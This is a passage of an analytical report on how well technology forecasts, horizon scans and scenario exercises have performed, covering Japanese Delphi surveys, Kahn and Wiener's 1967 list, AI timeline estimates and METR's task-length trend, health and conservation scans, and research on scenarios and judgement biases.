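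Asking experts the same questions again doesn't clearly improve their forecasts. Yokoo and Koshiba, in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, found that a second round narrowed the range of answers for about half the topics and moved the forecast date two or three years later for about a fifth. *Delphi Critique*, which examines this survey method more generally, attributes such agreement to group suggestion rather than real consensus. It also finds that laypeople and experts gave indistinguishable results in most cases.

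### One hundred innovations by the year 2000

Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist and one of the founders of scenario planning, published *The Year 2000* with Anthony Wiener in 1967. They wrote, much as King did in 2006, that they weren't trying to predict any particular aspect of the future. They also listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century.

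For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts from industry and universities to rate all 100 forecasts from 1 (most accurate) to 5 (least accurate). About 45% had an average score of 2 or lower, which counted as accurate. The experts rated the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication and widespread business use of computers highly. They gave the worst ratings to the forecasts of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

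This is a better test of timing than the Japanese reviews because every forecast had the same deadline. Kahn and Wiener also said enough about their confidence for others to check it, writing that they would "probably agree" with 90–95% of the estimates that these innovations were very likely. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, takes this to mean that they expected nine in ten to come true, and thinks they were overconfident even on a more lenient reading. A forecaster who gave every item a 90% chance would have a Brier score of 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

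Accuracy varied greatly by field. Albright found that about 80% of the computing and communication forecasts were right, which he credits to steady trends in the underlying technology and to falling costs that let more people experiment. Kay (1998) argues in *The future is not what it used to be* that forecasts made in 1966 by extending the past pace of change would have been far too high for materials, transport and medicines. Electronics was the one large area where they would have been too low. Kahn and Wiener may have been good at forecasting computers, or they may have been equally optimistic about every field and lucky that computing advanced as fast as they expected.

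### Which forecasts do better

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine attributes of forecasts from many sources and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect. Forecasts with shorter horizons were more accurate, as were those made with quantitative methods. But events forecast by experts were the most likely to happen eventually. The researchers therefore think experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods are best for predicting when.

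Their result fits the Japanese record, in which most topics eventually came at least partly true, but often not when forecast. Forecasters use quantitative methods where they have a measured trend, so some of those methods' advantage may come from easier subjects, and the result alone doesn't justify replacing a ministry's experts with trend extrapolation. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts came out too early about as often as too late, and that those about computers did better than most. Forecasts in government documents needed more interpretation than others but succeeded about as often.

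In the 1990s Britain asked its own experts to estimate when technological developments would occur. Brandes (2009), in *The UK technology foresight programme*, later assessed their estimates. One survey is a weaker test than Japan's series, and this one was part of a hurried programme. The Royal Society complained at the time that tight timetables had pushed the panels to draw conclusions before they had fully analysed the data.

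IARPA's *Forecasting Science & Technology (ForeST)* set out a better design, in which about 10,000 specialists would forecast 1,000 scientific and technical events a year and have every forecast scored. The programme was due to run from June 2013 to June 2015, which is long enough to learn who can forecast next year's patents but too short to test forecasts of technology in 2035.

### Why the record is hard to read

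Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, examined how accurate forecasts of ten years or more have been. His main finding was that we can't learn much from past exercises. Many forecasts were too vague to judge, and he could not easily find the facts needed to check others. Few forecasters had stated their confidence, and there was seldom a simple rival method to compare their forecasts with.

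Kahn and Wiener forecast "new techniques for keeping physically fit and/or acquiring physical skills". Albright's judges disagreed a good deal about this forecast because an aerobics video could qualify. A result of 70% would be poor if the topics were nearly certain and excellent if they were unlikely, so a baseline is needed to interpret it.

People also choose which forecasts to remember, so a sceptic can list many that were too optimistic and an enthusiast can list many that were too cautious. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* accepts that most technology forecasts are too optimistic, and gives underwater cities and commuting by helicopter as examples. But mobile phones surprised even some of their inventors.

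People who check every forecast still get very different results. The inventor Ray Kurzweil counted 78% of one batch of his own predictions as entirely correct. Dan Luu, a software engineer, graded the work of many futurists and concluded that their record is quite bad. *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy* summarises his case against the more favourable assessments by Holden Karnofsky and the research group Arb. Both sides have to interpret ambiguous sentences, and their interpretation can change whether a forecast counts as right or wrong.

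Checking forecasts too soon causes a less obvious bias, because the review includes every technology that arrived early but misses those with the longest delays. Suppose someone forecast that ten technologies would arrive in 2000. Seven arrived in 1995, 1996, 1998, 1999, 2001, 2002 and 2004, two more in 2012 and 2020, and one never did. A reviewer in 2005 sees seven arrivals that came 0.7 years early on average, and may conclude that the forecaster was nearly perfect. A reviewer in 2021 sees nine arrivals that came three years late on average, and one failure.

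A commenter in the discussion *How feasible is long-range forecasting?* argues that feasibility is not a yes-or-no question, because some things are obviously easier to forecast than others. The best long-range study so far, *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023), supports this. It scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would move. Accuracy also fell faster with the length of the forecast on subjects where the specialists had no advantage to begin with.

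The researchers had picked things that change slowly. Still, a nuclear programme resembles some of the technologies that governments worry about, since a few actors build it over many years with equipment that others can see. A border, by contrast, can move suddenly when a government falls. A planner could ask whether a technology is more like a nuclear programme or a border before deciding how much to trust a predicted date.

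### Early dates for AI

AI researchers have given dates since the field began. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell expected a computer to become world chess champion within ten years, and it took 39. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction, about as far ahead as the Japanese panels kept placing a treatment for the spread of cancer. Experts' predictions did not differ noticeably from those of non-experts.

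In October 2016 the American government's National Science and Technology Council gave a rough forecast for general AI, meaning a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. In a report called *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, the council accepted what it took to be the consensus of private-sector experts, that such a system would not arrive for "at least decades". It advised that long-term worries about superintelligent AI should have little effect on current policy, partly because it thought the right near-term policies were almost the same whether or not the worries were justified.

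"Decades" means at least two, so an arrival before October 2036 would prove that forecast wrong. Only one decade has passed, so nobody can call it wrong yet. The council could reasonably report what experts believed, but officials had little evidence then that experts could predict the timing well, and they have only slightly more now.

In Japan, forecast dates for AI had disappeared by 2010 because NISTEP had stopped asking for them. 岸本 and 富澤 (2025), in *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移*, searched all the surveys for topics that mention AI. They found 13 in 1987 and 14 in 1992, then one in 2005 and none in 2010. Two years later, a neural network won a well-known image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and the present boom began. The 2025 survey has 44 AI topics, including a general-purpose AI that outperforms specialists. The number of AI topics seems to follow enthusiasm in the years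 just before each survey, so the 2010 survey offered no AI forecasts shortly before the boom, when they would have been most useful.

### AI forecasts in late 2026

The best-known current forecasts of advanced AI differ by decades, partly because they describe different events.

| Source | Event | Condition | Middle estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Science continues without major disruption | 2047 |
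| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | The same | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, 2026 | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | It arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI, July 2026 | One system passes a set of tests that includes exam mathematics and an old video game | None | August 2028 |
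| Metaculus, first general AI, July 2026 | One system passes harder tests, including a two-hour Turing test and assembling a model car | None | October 2032 |

The two AI Impacts figures should worry anyone who wants to use such surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers, which asked some about tasks and others about occupations. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they were 69 years apart. The date for tasks had also moved 13 years earlier since the previous survey, a year before. Experts in Japan moved their dates six years later between surveys, about half as much in five times as long.

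The Forecasting Research Institute's date of 2050 assumes that such AI arrives before 2100. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel's middle estimate of the chance that it does is 80%, which implies roughly half that, or 40%, for arrival by 2050. An official who wrote "experts expect AGI in 2050" in a briefing would leave out the one in five chance that it doesn't arrive this century. The Institute's superforecasters, who have an excellent record on short-range questions, gave 2047 on the same assumption.

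The AI Futures Project, a small group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, focuses on an earlier event, the point at which AI can replace all the programmers at a leading AI company. Its scenario *AI 2027* (2025) put this in March 2027. In December 2025 the group published a new model that gave dates about three years later than its previous one. The group's work is unusually easy to check because it defines its milestones and publishes its calculations, but a shift of three years in eight months shows that a detailed model can still be fragile.

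### Forecasts that have resolved

Some older AI forecasts can now be checked. In a 2016 survey of 352 researchers, the median forecasts were 2024 for machine translation as good as an amateur's and 2026 for AI-written school essays that earn high marks. Translation reached that level at about the expected time, but language models were writing good school essays by 2023, about three years early.

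Forecasters have done worse on benchmarks, which are standard tests whose scores anyone can compare. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had professional forecasters predict AI scores a year ahead. They expected the best model to score about 13% on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022, and it scored 50%. But they slightly overestimated progress on a test of whether image recognition can resist deliberate tricks.

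In a similar test in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and AI experts when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters' median estimate was 2035 and the AI experts' was 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. In 2026 the Institute said recent benchmark results suggested that the median expert on its current panel was still substantially underestimating progress.

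These misses are in the same direction, but they are less independent than they look. Several concern mathematics, and a new training method can raise scores on every mathematics test at once. The organisers also chose tests that AI did badly on and that researchers were trying to improve its scores on. An official can conclude that since about 2021 forecasters have underestimated how fast measured AI capability would improve. Moving every AI forecast five years earlier would be a mistake, because forecasts of AI in the workplace have often been too early.

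### Extending the task-length trend

In March 2025 METR estimated that the length of software tasks that AI completes with a 50% success rate had doubled every seven months since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, reached that success rate on tasks that take a skilled person about an hour.

Going from one hour to twelve takes about 3.6 doublings, or 25 months at seven months each, so the trend pointed to March 2027. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is about twelve hours. The trend correctly predicted an increase, but its date was 13 months too late. A doubling time of four months would have given a much closer date, roughly May 2026, but nobody could have been sure in early 2025 that the faster pace would last.

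The next measured model, Claude Mythos Preview, reached a time horizon of at least 16 hours in March 2026. The dates below start from 16 hours and assume 160 working hours in a month and 2,000 in a year. The fastest pace is from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and is for models since 2024. The middle pace is close to the doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months in Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

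| Doubling time | Month-long tasks | Year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| 4 months | April 2027 | July 2028 |
| 7 months | February 2028 | April 2030 |

The dates implied by the three paces differ by about 13 months for month-long tasks and by more than two years for year-long ones. If the estimated pace is wrong, the error in the date grows in proportion to the number of doublings the forecaster projects. Random variation between models adds further error, which grows more slowly.

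The starting point is also uncertain. METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable because its current task set has too few tasks that long, and in March 2026 it corrected a modelling choice that had inflated recent values by up to 20%. A 20% error hardly affects the forecast dates, since it equals about a third of a doubling. The shortage of long tasks matters more, because it may leave nobody able to tell when AI can complete month-long tasks.

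METR's measure covers only structured tasks and uses a success rate of 50%. A company can't leave an AI system unattended on month-long projects if half of them fail. The tasks a system can complete 80% of the time are much shorter, though their length has been growing at a similar pace.

### From capability to adoption and law

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at the work within five years, or perhaps ten. AI has since matched specialists at reading some kinds of image, but ten years after his forecast, British and American hospitals are still short of radiologists. A hospital needs approval for a new system, someone to take responsibility for its mistakes and a way to pay for it. Radiologists also do more than read images.

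The Japanese solar forecasts show the same difference. Experts in 1971 expected materials that turn more than 20% of sunlight into electricity by 1984, and reviewers marked this as realised. Experts in later surveys expected large amorphous silicon panels with that efficiency by 1998 and then by 2004, but these had still not arrived in 2009. Solar power did spread around the world, but mostly with a different form of silicon. German subsidies and Chinese factories helped it spread, and a trend in laboratory results could not have predicted either.

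The timing of laws is even harder to forecast, because it can depend on an election, a scandal or one stubborn negotiator. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, mainly to regulate particular uses of AI such as hiring. ChatGPT was released while legislators were still negotiating. They added rules for general-purpose models, and the law came into force in August 2024. Someone who had predicted the month of ChatGPT's release would still not have known when legislators would add those rules or when the law would come into force. Once a law has passed, officials can read its deadlines in the text, although legislators sometimes move them.

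### Which dates a government can use

Forecasters can predict rough dates a year or two ahead when a technology follows a measured trend. METR's trend was off by 13 months on a forecast of about two years, an error a department could have allowed for in its plans. The claim that nobody can predict dates is about right for breakthroughs more than ten years away, such as the cancer treatment or Dolly. At that range, a forecast of a single year is close to worthless, though experts have been right more often than wrong about whether an important technology would arrive within thirty years, if one accepts the lenient scoring.

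Between those horizons, a forecast's usefulness depends mostly on what has to happen before the predicted date. Forecasts are more useful when people must first build something large and visible, or when costs have been falling steadily for years. They are much worse when the date depends on a new idea or on millions of people changing how they work.

The British AI scenarios end in 2030, about four years after the government published them. The task-length trend has been tested only once, over about half that span, but 2030 is close enough for the trend to be somewhat informative. The Government Office for Science could assign only rough probabilities to the three capability trajectories and would need to revise them every few months. It would have much less evidence about adoption, where even people reviewing old forecasts struggle to say in which year a technology became widespread.

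## Whether scans and scenarios find what matters and improve judgement

A scan is useful if it draws officials' attention to an issue that later matters, even if the issue arrives ten years sooner than they expected. Scenarios are useful if officials judge better after working with them, whether or not the scenarios come true. Researchers have tested whether scans and scenarios do these things, but not often, given that governments have used both for decades.

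### The first conservation scan, ten years later

The most careful check of a horizon scan comes from conservation science. In 2006 President George W. Bush announced a programme to introduce biofuels, and the European Union adopted similar policies. Conservationists had not discussed the environmental harm, which became clear only much later. In *Conservation issues on the horizon*, Sutherland and Ockendon (2019) write that this episode led to an annual scan of conservation issues. They thought conservationists could perhaps have foreseen the harm if anyone had been looking.

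In *Ten Years On*, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) examined what had become of the 15 issues from the first scan, in 2009. They reviewed the evidence on each issue, counted how often scientific papers and news reports mentioned it before and after the scan, and scored its change in importance. Five issues had widespread effects, including microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and the use of mobile phones to collect environmental data. Six had moderate effects, one had low effects and three had not emerged.

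Eleven of the 15 issues therefore had at least moderate effects. Sutherland and Ockendon write that "almost all" the issues had grown in importance, which slightly overstates the result.

It matters how obscure the issues were in 2009, because a list of well-known problems would have scored just as well. Soon after the scan, the organisers surveyed about a dozen conservation organisations. About three-quarters had not heard of microplastics as an issue and about half had not heard of synthetic meat, but fewer than a third were unaware of mobile sensing. The panel therefore gave most of them an early warning about microplastics.

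The check has two weaknesses. The people who ran the scan also led the review, and they had to judge what counts as a moderate effect. The number of scientific papers rises every year, so most topics get more mentions over a decade. A stricter test would also follow the issues that the panel considered and rejected. If the same share of those (11 out of 15) had grown, the panel's choices would have added nothing.

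The organisers' later reviews are less systematic. In *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2025*, Sutherland, Brotherton and colleagues look back at the 2015 list but mainly summarise the issues that had grown as expected. They write that the adoption of electric vehicles "far exceeded projections", but they compare two different measures. The projection was that 2% of all the world's passenger cars might be electric by 2020, while the 5% they compare it with is the share of cars sold that year. The International Energy Agency put the electric share of all cars at about 1% at the end of 2020, so the projection was roughly double the actual figure. The panel was still right to pick electric cars, but the example shows how easily organisers reviewing their own scan can count a missed forecast as a success.

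The panel's list for 2016 included artificial superintelligence. Ten years later, its members reported that conservationists now use AI to identify species and analyse recordings, which is useful but is not superintelligence. To judge whether the panel was right, an official would have to decide whether the issue was AI in general or the much more extreme technology the panel had named.

### Hits and false alarms in medicine

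Health services scan for new drugs and devices so they can assess them before doctors start asking for them. They usually look only a few years ahead and make many predictions, so their accuracy is easier to check.

*Assessing the accuracy of forecasting* (Simpson, Hyde and colleagues, 2004) tested the National Horizon Scanning Centre in Birmingham, the main British early-warning system for health technologies. It compared the centre's predictions of impact with experts' opinions three to five years later. The centre had flagged 71% of the technologies the experts judged important and dismissed 73% of those they didn't, but only 14% of the technologies it flagged were judged important.

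The percentages and their margins of error fit the following counts, or something very close to them.

| | Mattered, according to experts | Did not matter |
|---|---|---|
| Centre predicted an impact | 5 hits | 30 false alarms |
| Centre predicted no impact | 2 misses | 81 correct dismissals |

Most of the warnings were false because only about 7 of the 118 technologies mattered. How much reading the centre saved is a better measure of its value than how often it was right, since a centre that dismissed everything would have been right 94% of the time, against 73% for the real one, and found none of the important technologies. An official who looked only at the 35 flagged technologies would have read 30% of the list and found five of the seven important ones, compared with about two from 35 picked at random.

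With only seven important technologies, the share that the centre caught is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 36% to 92%).

Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues (2025), in *PD155 RedETS Horizon Scanning*, looked at a Spanish scan that identified 338 emerging health technologies between 2016 and 2023. In a preliminary analysis of the scan's main sources, 31% of the technologies had later received a full assessment, in every case three years after the scan identified them. This suggests that the scan was early enough to be useful. But the network that runs the scan also carries out assessments, so it may have assessed some technologies because the scan had found them. The result also doesn't show whether the scan missed technologies that needed an assessment.

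### Why misses are the hardest to count

The two misses in the British study were technologies that the centre had noticed and judged unimportant. The table could not include technologies that nobody at the centre had noticed, because there were no predictions about them to check. The true number of misses may therefore be higher, and no one can determine it from the centre's files.

To count what scanners missed, a reviewer needs a list of what mattered from another source. Singapore's health scanners had identified 1,703 technologies in four years. *PD156 Scanning The Right Horizons* (Ng, Ju and colleagues, 2025) compared the technologies that Singapore had assessed in depth with such a list, the top ten health trends chosen by a Canadian agency.

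A second list also allows a rough estimate of how many issues both organisations missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose one scan found 20 issues that later mattered, another found 15, and 10 were on both lists. The second scan found half of the first scan's issues. If it also found half of all the issues that mattered, there were 30. Together the two scans found 25, so both missed about five.

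This estimate works only if the scans are independent. Scanners who read the same journals will find and miss many of the same issues. The large overlap then makes the estimate of shared misses too low, and the estimate falls further as the scanners' blind spots become more similar.

If horizon-scanning teams kept lists of the issues they rejected, later reviewers could tell whether a team had missed an issue or had found it and dropped it. At present, they often can't. O'Connor, Eastaugh and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review of horizon scanning approaches used to identify emerging research*, found five scans that had looked for new research methods, all in environmental and earth science. None clearly reported how the scanners had filtered what they found. In health, *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies* notes that scanners have no standard guidance on what to report about how they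 identify, select and prioritise technologies.

A successful warning can also look like a false alarm. Simpson and colleagues note that the British centre existed partly to control how new technologies spread, so some technologies may have had little impact because the centre warned about them. The conservation panel's 2016 list included unregulated fishing in the central Arctic Ocean, which an international agreement that took effect in 2021 bans for at least 16 years. If the fish survive, a reviewer might wrongly conclude that the threat was never real. But the panel can't take credit for their protection, because five Arctic states had already declared in July 2015 that they would keep their fleets out.

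### The British scans after twenty years

The Horizon Scanning Centre's two scans of 2006 have had no review comparable to the conservation review, but a few of their claims are specific enough to check. Satter reported that the compilers thought artificial retinas and drugs that would dramatically extend life were only a decade away.

The scans were right about artificial retinas, at least in a narrow sense. The American company Second Sight received European approval for its Argus II implant in 2011 and American approval in 2013. A camera on a pair of glasses sends signals to 60 electrodes on the retina, which lets some blind people see patches of light, movement and the outlines of large objects. In December 2016, almost exactly ten years after the scans came out, the English health service agreed to pay for ten patients to receive the implant.

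Only about 350 people received the implant, and Second Sight stopped making it in 2019, which left patients with devices in their eyes that nobody would repair or upgrade. Later implants work better. Holz and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2025 that they had given a newer one to 38 people who had lost their central vision. Of the 32 they tested a year after implantation, 26 could see meaningfully better. A health official would have been right to prepare for a small, expensive treatment by 2016, but a cure for blindness has still not arrived.

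The compilers were wrong about life-extending drugs. Ten years after the decade ended, no trial has shown that any drug dramatically lengthens human life. The compilers may have expected such a drug because researchers reported in November 2006, a few weeks before the release, that resveratrol, a compound found in red wine, helped overfed mice live longer. GlaxoSmithKline paid $720 million in 2008 for a company developing related drugs, but the purchase produced no treatment for ageing. Other drugs have since lengthened the lives of mice, but human trials are slow because people live so long.

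The compilers had more evidence for the claim about retinal implants than for the one about life-extending drugs. Second Sight had already put a simpler retinal implant into patients in 2002, so its engineers mostly had to improve an existing device. Nobody had a drug that lengthened human life at all. Nobody has built the lunar base that one paper expected by 2020, either.

These checks don't give a success rate for the scans, because journalists chose the examples for being striking, and striking claims probably fail more often than dull ones about landfill or pensions. To count misses, a reviewer would need to list what mattered most to British policy over the past twenty years and compare that list with all 246 papers. The banking crisis would count as a partial hit because of the paper on financial fragility. For Covid-19, the reviewer would have to decide whether a general paper on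 pandemics was enough to count as a hit, given that experts had been warning about pandemics for decades.

### Robot rights in 2026

The robot-rights paper's timescale starts in 2027, but some people have already called for such rights, or something close to them. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" so that they could be liable for damage. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter, and the Commission did not adopt the idea. In 2025 a small group called the United Foundation of AI Rights began campaigning on behalf of AI systems, some of which it counts as members.

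Philosophers have shifted their attention from robots voting and paying taxes to whether AI software can suffer. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious or otherwise matter morally in the near future, and that companies should start to prepare. Anthropic began research on the subject and in August 2025 allowed two of its Claude models to end persistently abusive conversations, though it said it was very uncertain whether its models had any moral status. The same month, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, argued that there was no evidence of conscious AI and that companies should avoid building systems that seem conscious, because people will demand rights for them.

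Lawmakers have mostly moved against legal rights for AI. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies legal personhood to AI, and Utah did the same in 2024. No country seems to have given an AI system rights that a court would enforce, although Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen. In Britain, the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, raised the possibility of legal personality for AI in a July 2025 discussion paper, but it was mainly interested in who would be responsible when a highly autonomous system causes harm. The technology lawyers who criticised the 2006 paper had wanted the government to ask that question from the start.

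Companies and legal bodies now spend time on an issue that newspapers treated as a joke, which supports the paper's choice of subject more than Winfield and the other critics would have expected. But this record can't confirm the paper's forecast, because it is unclear whether the timescale applied to people calling for robot rights or to robots receiving them. The calls came earlier than forecast, and it is too soon to test whether robots will receive rights within the timescale.

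The paper also does not seem to have given Britain a head start. Its list of benefits, such as housing and "robo-healthcare", has little to do with the current debate about consciousness and liability. A scan can identify an issue that later becomes important but describe it in a way that does not help officials prepare.

### Scenarios and overconfidence

Psychologists can measure overconfidence by asking people for a range that they are 90% sure contains the answer to a question, such as the length of the Nile. If people judged their own knowledge correctly, nine out of ten ranges would contain the answer. In many experiments only about half do.

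In *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), Paul Schoemaker, a decision researcher who had worked with Shell's planners, reported experiments in which management students gave ranges for uncertain quantities with and without scenarios. Scenarios tended to make the ranges wider. Schoemaker thought scenarios work by setting one bias against another. People find a detailed story more believable than they should, so they start to take seriously an outcome that overconfidence had led them to ignore.

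Wider ranges are better for some people than for others. Suppose everyone makes their ranges 50% wider, and their errors follow a bell curve.

| | Ranges containing the answer before | After widening by half |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident official | 50% | 69% |
| Well-calibrated official | 90% | 99% |

The first official is still overconfident, but much less so. The second now gives wider ranges than she needs, and a plan that covers them all will cost more. Schoemaker's result is therefore an improvement only if his students were overconfident to begin with, as most people are.

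Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf tested a different bias in *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning* (2013). This was the framing effect, in which people often choose differently depending on how an option is worded, such as an 80% chance of success or a 20% chance of failure. Management students made a strategic decision using scenario planning, conventional planning tools or neither. The wording had less influence on the students who used scenarios, and their decisions were also rated higher in quality. The first result is more convincing because researchers can directly observe whether wording changes a choice. The case was invented, so they had to rely on ratings of decision quality and couldn't check which decisions would have worked.

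*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2015), by Shardul Phadnis and colleagues, reports field experiments with more experienced people at American workshops on freight transport. Practitioners judged whether to invest in particular roads, ports and railways, then worked through a scenario and judged the investments again. Their opinion of an investment rose if it was useful in that scenario and fell if it wasn't. People who had worked with several scenarios came to prefer more flexible investments.

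Planners would welcome the preference for flexibility. The effect of a single scenario is more worrying, because it changed how the practitioners rated a railway without giving them any evidence about which future was coming. If a health department holds a workshop only on futures in which AI is highly capable, its officials will probably think better of plans that depend on such AI afterwards.

### How unpacking inflates a probability

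Scenario writers divide a broad possibility into specific stories. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler showed in *Support Theory* (1994) that dividing a possibility this way can raise the total probability people give it. They asked Stanford students what share of American deaths had natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. Other students estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the figure rose from 32% to 53% when students estimated accidents, murders and the rest separately.

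The true shares were 92% and 8%, so unpacking made one estimate more accurate and the other less accurate. Unpacking raises the total whether people have forgotten real possibilities or already give them too much weight, so it helps in the first case and harms in the second.

Expertise doesn't seem to prevent this. In a 1995 study, Donald Redelmeier and colleagues described a patient to 52 doctors and asked each to estimate the chance of one of four outcomes, which ranged from death in hospital to survival for more than ten years. Exactly one of the four had to happen, but the average estimates added up to 164%.

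A health ministry could make the same mistake with care robots. Suppose its officials think that in 2040 the robots will be rare (50%), common (30%) or withdrawn from use (20%). The scenario writers find withdrawal the most dramatic future and split it into branches according to the main reason for it. The officials then judge the probability of each branch separately.

| Future in 2040 | First estimate | After unpacking |
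|---|---|---|
| Rare | 50% | 50% |
| Common | 30% | 30% |
| Withdrawn after patients die | | 12% |
| Withdrawn after a cyberattack | | 10% |
| Withdrawn after a court ruling | | 9% |
| Withdrawn because the maker goes bankrupt | | 9% |
| Withdrawn, all reasons | 20% | 40% |
| Total | 100% | 120% |

Each branch looks reasonable, but the chance of withdrawal has doubled without any new evidence. Dividing every probability by 1.2 brings the total back to 100% but still leaves withdrawal at 33%, well above the original 20%, because the writers unpacked only one of the three futures. It would be safer to set the total for withdrawal first and then divide it among the four reasons, or to unpack all three futures in equal detail.

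Philip Tetlock found the same problem among political experts. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he described exercises in which experts imagined detailed paths to different futures for a country. One covered Quebec's possible secession from Canada. As the experts thought through more branches, they found more of them plausible, until the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive futures added up to well over one. They also gave higher probabilities to dramatic changes, most of which never happened, so the exercises tended to make their forecasts worse.

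Scenarios did more harm to the judgement of the experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas, change their minds readily and were already open to many outcomes. Those he called hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, were better at dismissing scenarios that didn't fit it. This is awkward for scenario planners, because the foxes had been the better forecasters in his main study.

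### Who gains from a scenario workshop

Schoemaker's and Tetlock's findings are compatible. In both, scenarios made people take more possibilities seriously, which corrected an error for people who had considered too few but created one for people who had already considered many. The tasks also differed. Schoemaker asked students for price ranges, and widening a range can't break the rules of probability. Tetlock asked experts for the chances of different futures, and an expert who raises one chance has to lower another, which many forget to do.

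If each vivid scenario makes its own future seem more likely, officials setting budgets may spend too much on the dramatic futures and too little on whatever the scenarios leave out. Scenario planners can fairly reply that the 2026 British scenarios come without probabilities, so officials have no totals to get wrong. The same bias could still affect their budgets, and it would be harder to notice without probabilities that visibly add up to 120%.

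A department could reduce the risk by asking participants for rough probabilities before and after the workshop. If an official's ranges were very narrow beforehand, some widening is probably good. If the probabilities she gives mutually exclusive futures now add up to more than 100%, she should revise them before using them.

It is harder to say how closely the people in these experiments resemble officials. Management students are younger and know less about the subject, and they lose nothing if an imaginary company fails. Officials are more likely to have a policy to defend, which could make them more overconfident than students or better at explaining away a scenario. They also rarely decide alone. A department's view passes through several managers, the Treasury and a minister, and most of these people will not have attended the workshop. Tetlock's experts and the freight practitioners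 are closer to the people who advise governments, and their results give more reason for caution than the students' results do.

The experiments also measured judgement soon after the exercise, so they don't show whether an official would still think differently six months later, when the budget is due. Few researchers have tested this, and James Derbyshire and colleagues argued in 2023 that the study of scenarios needs many more experiments. The best-known results still seem to lack large independent replications, and the 2025 evaluations discussed above cover scanning, not scenarios. There is enough evidence to say that scenarios change what people think, but much weaker evidence that this change leads to better decisions in government.
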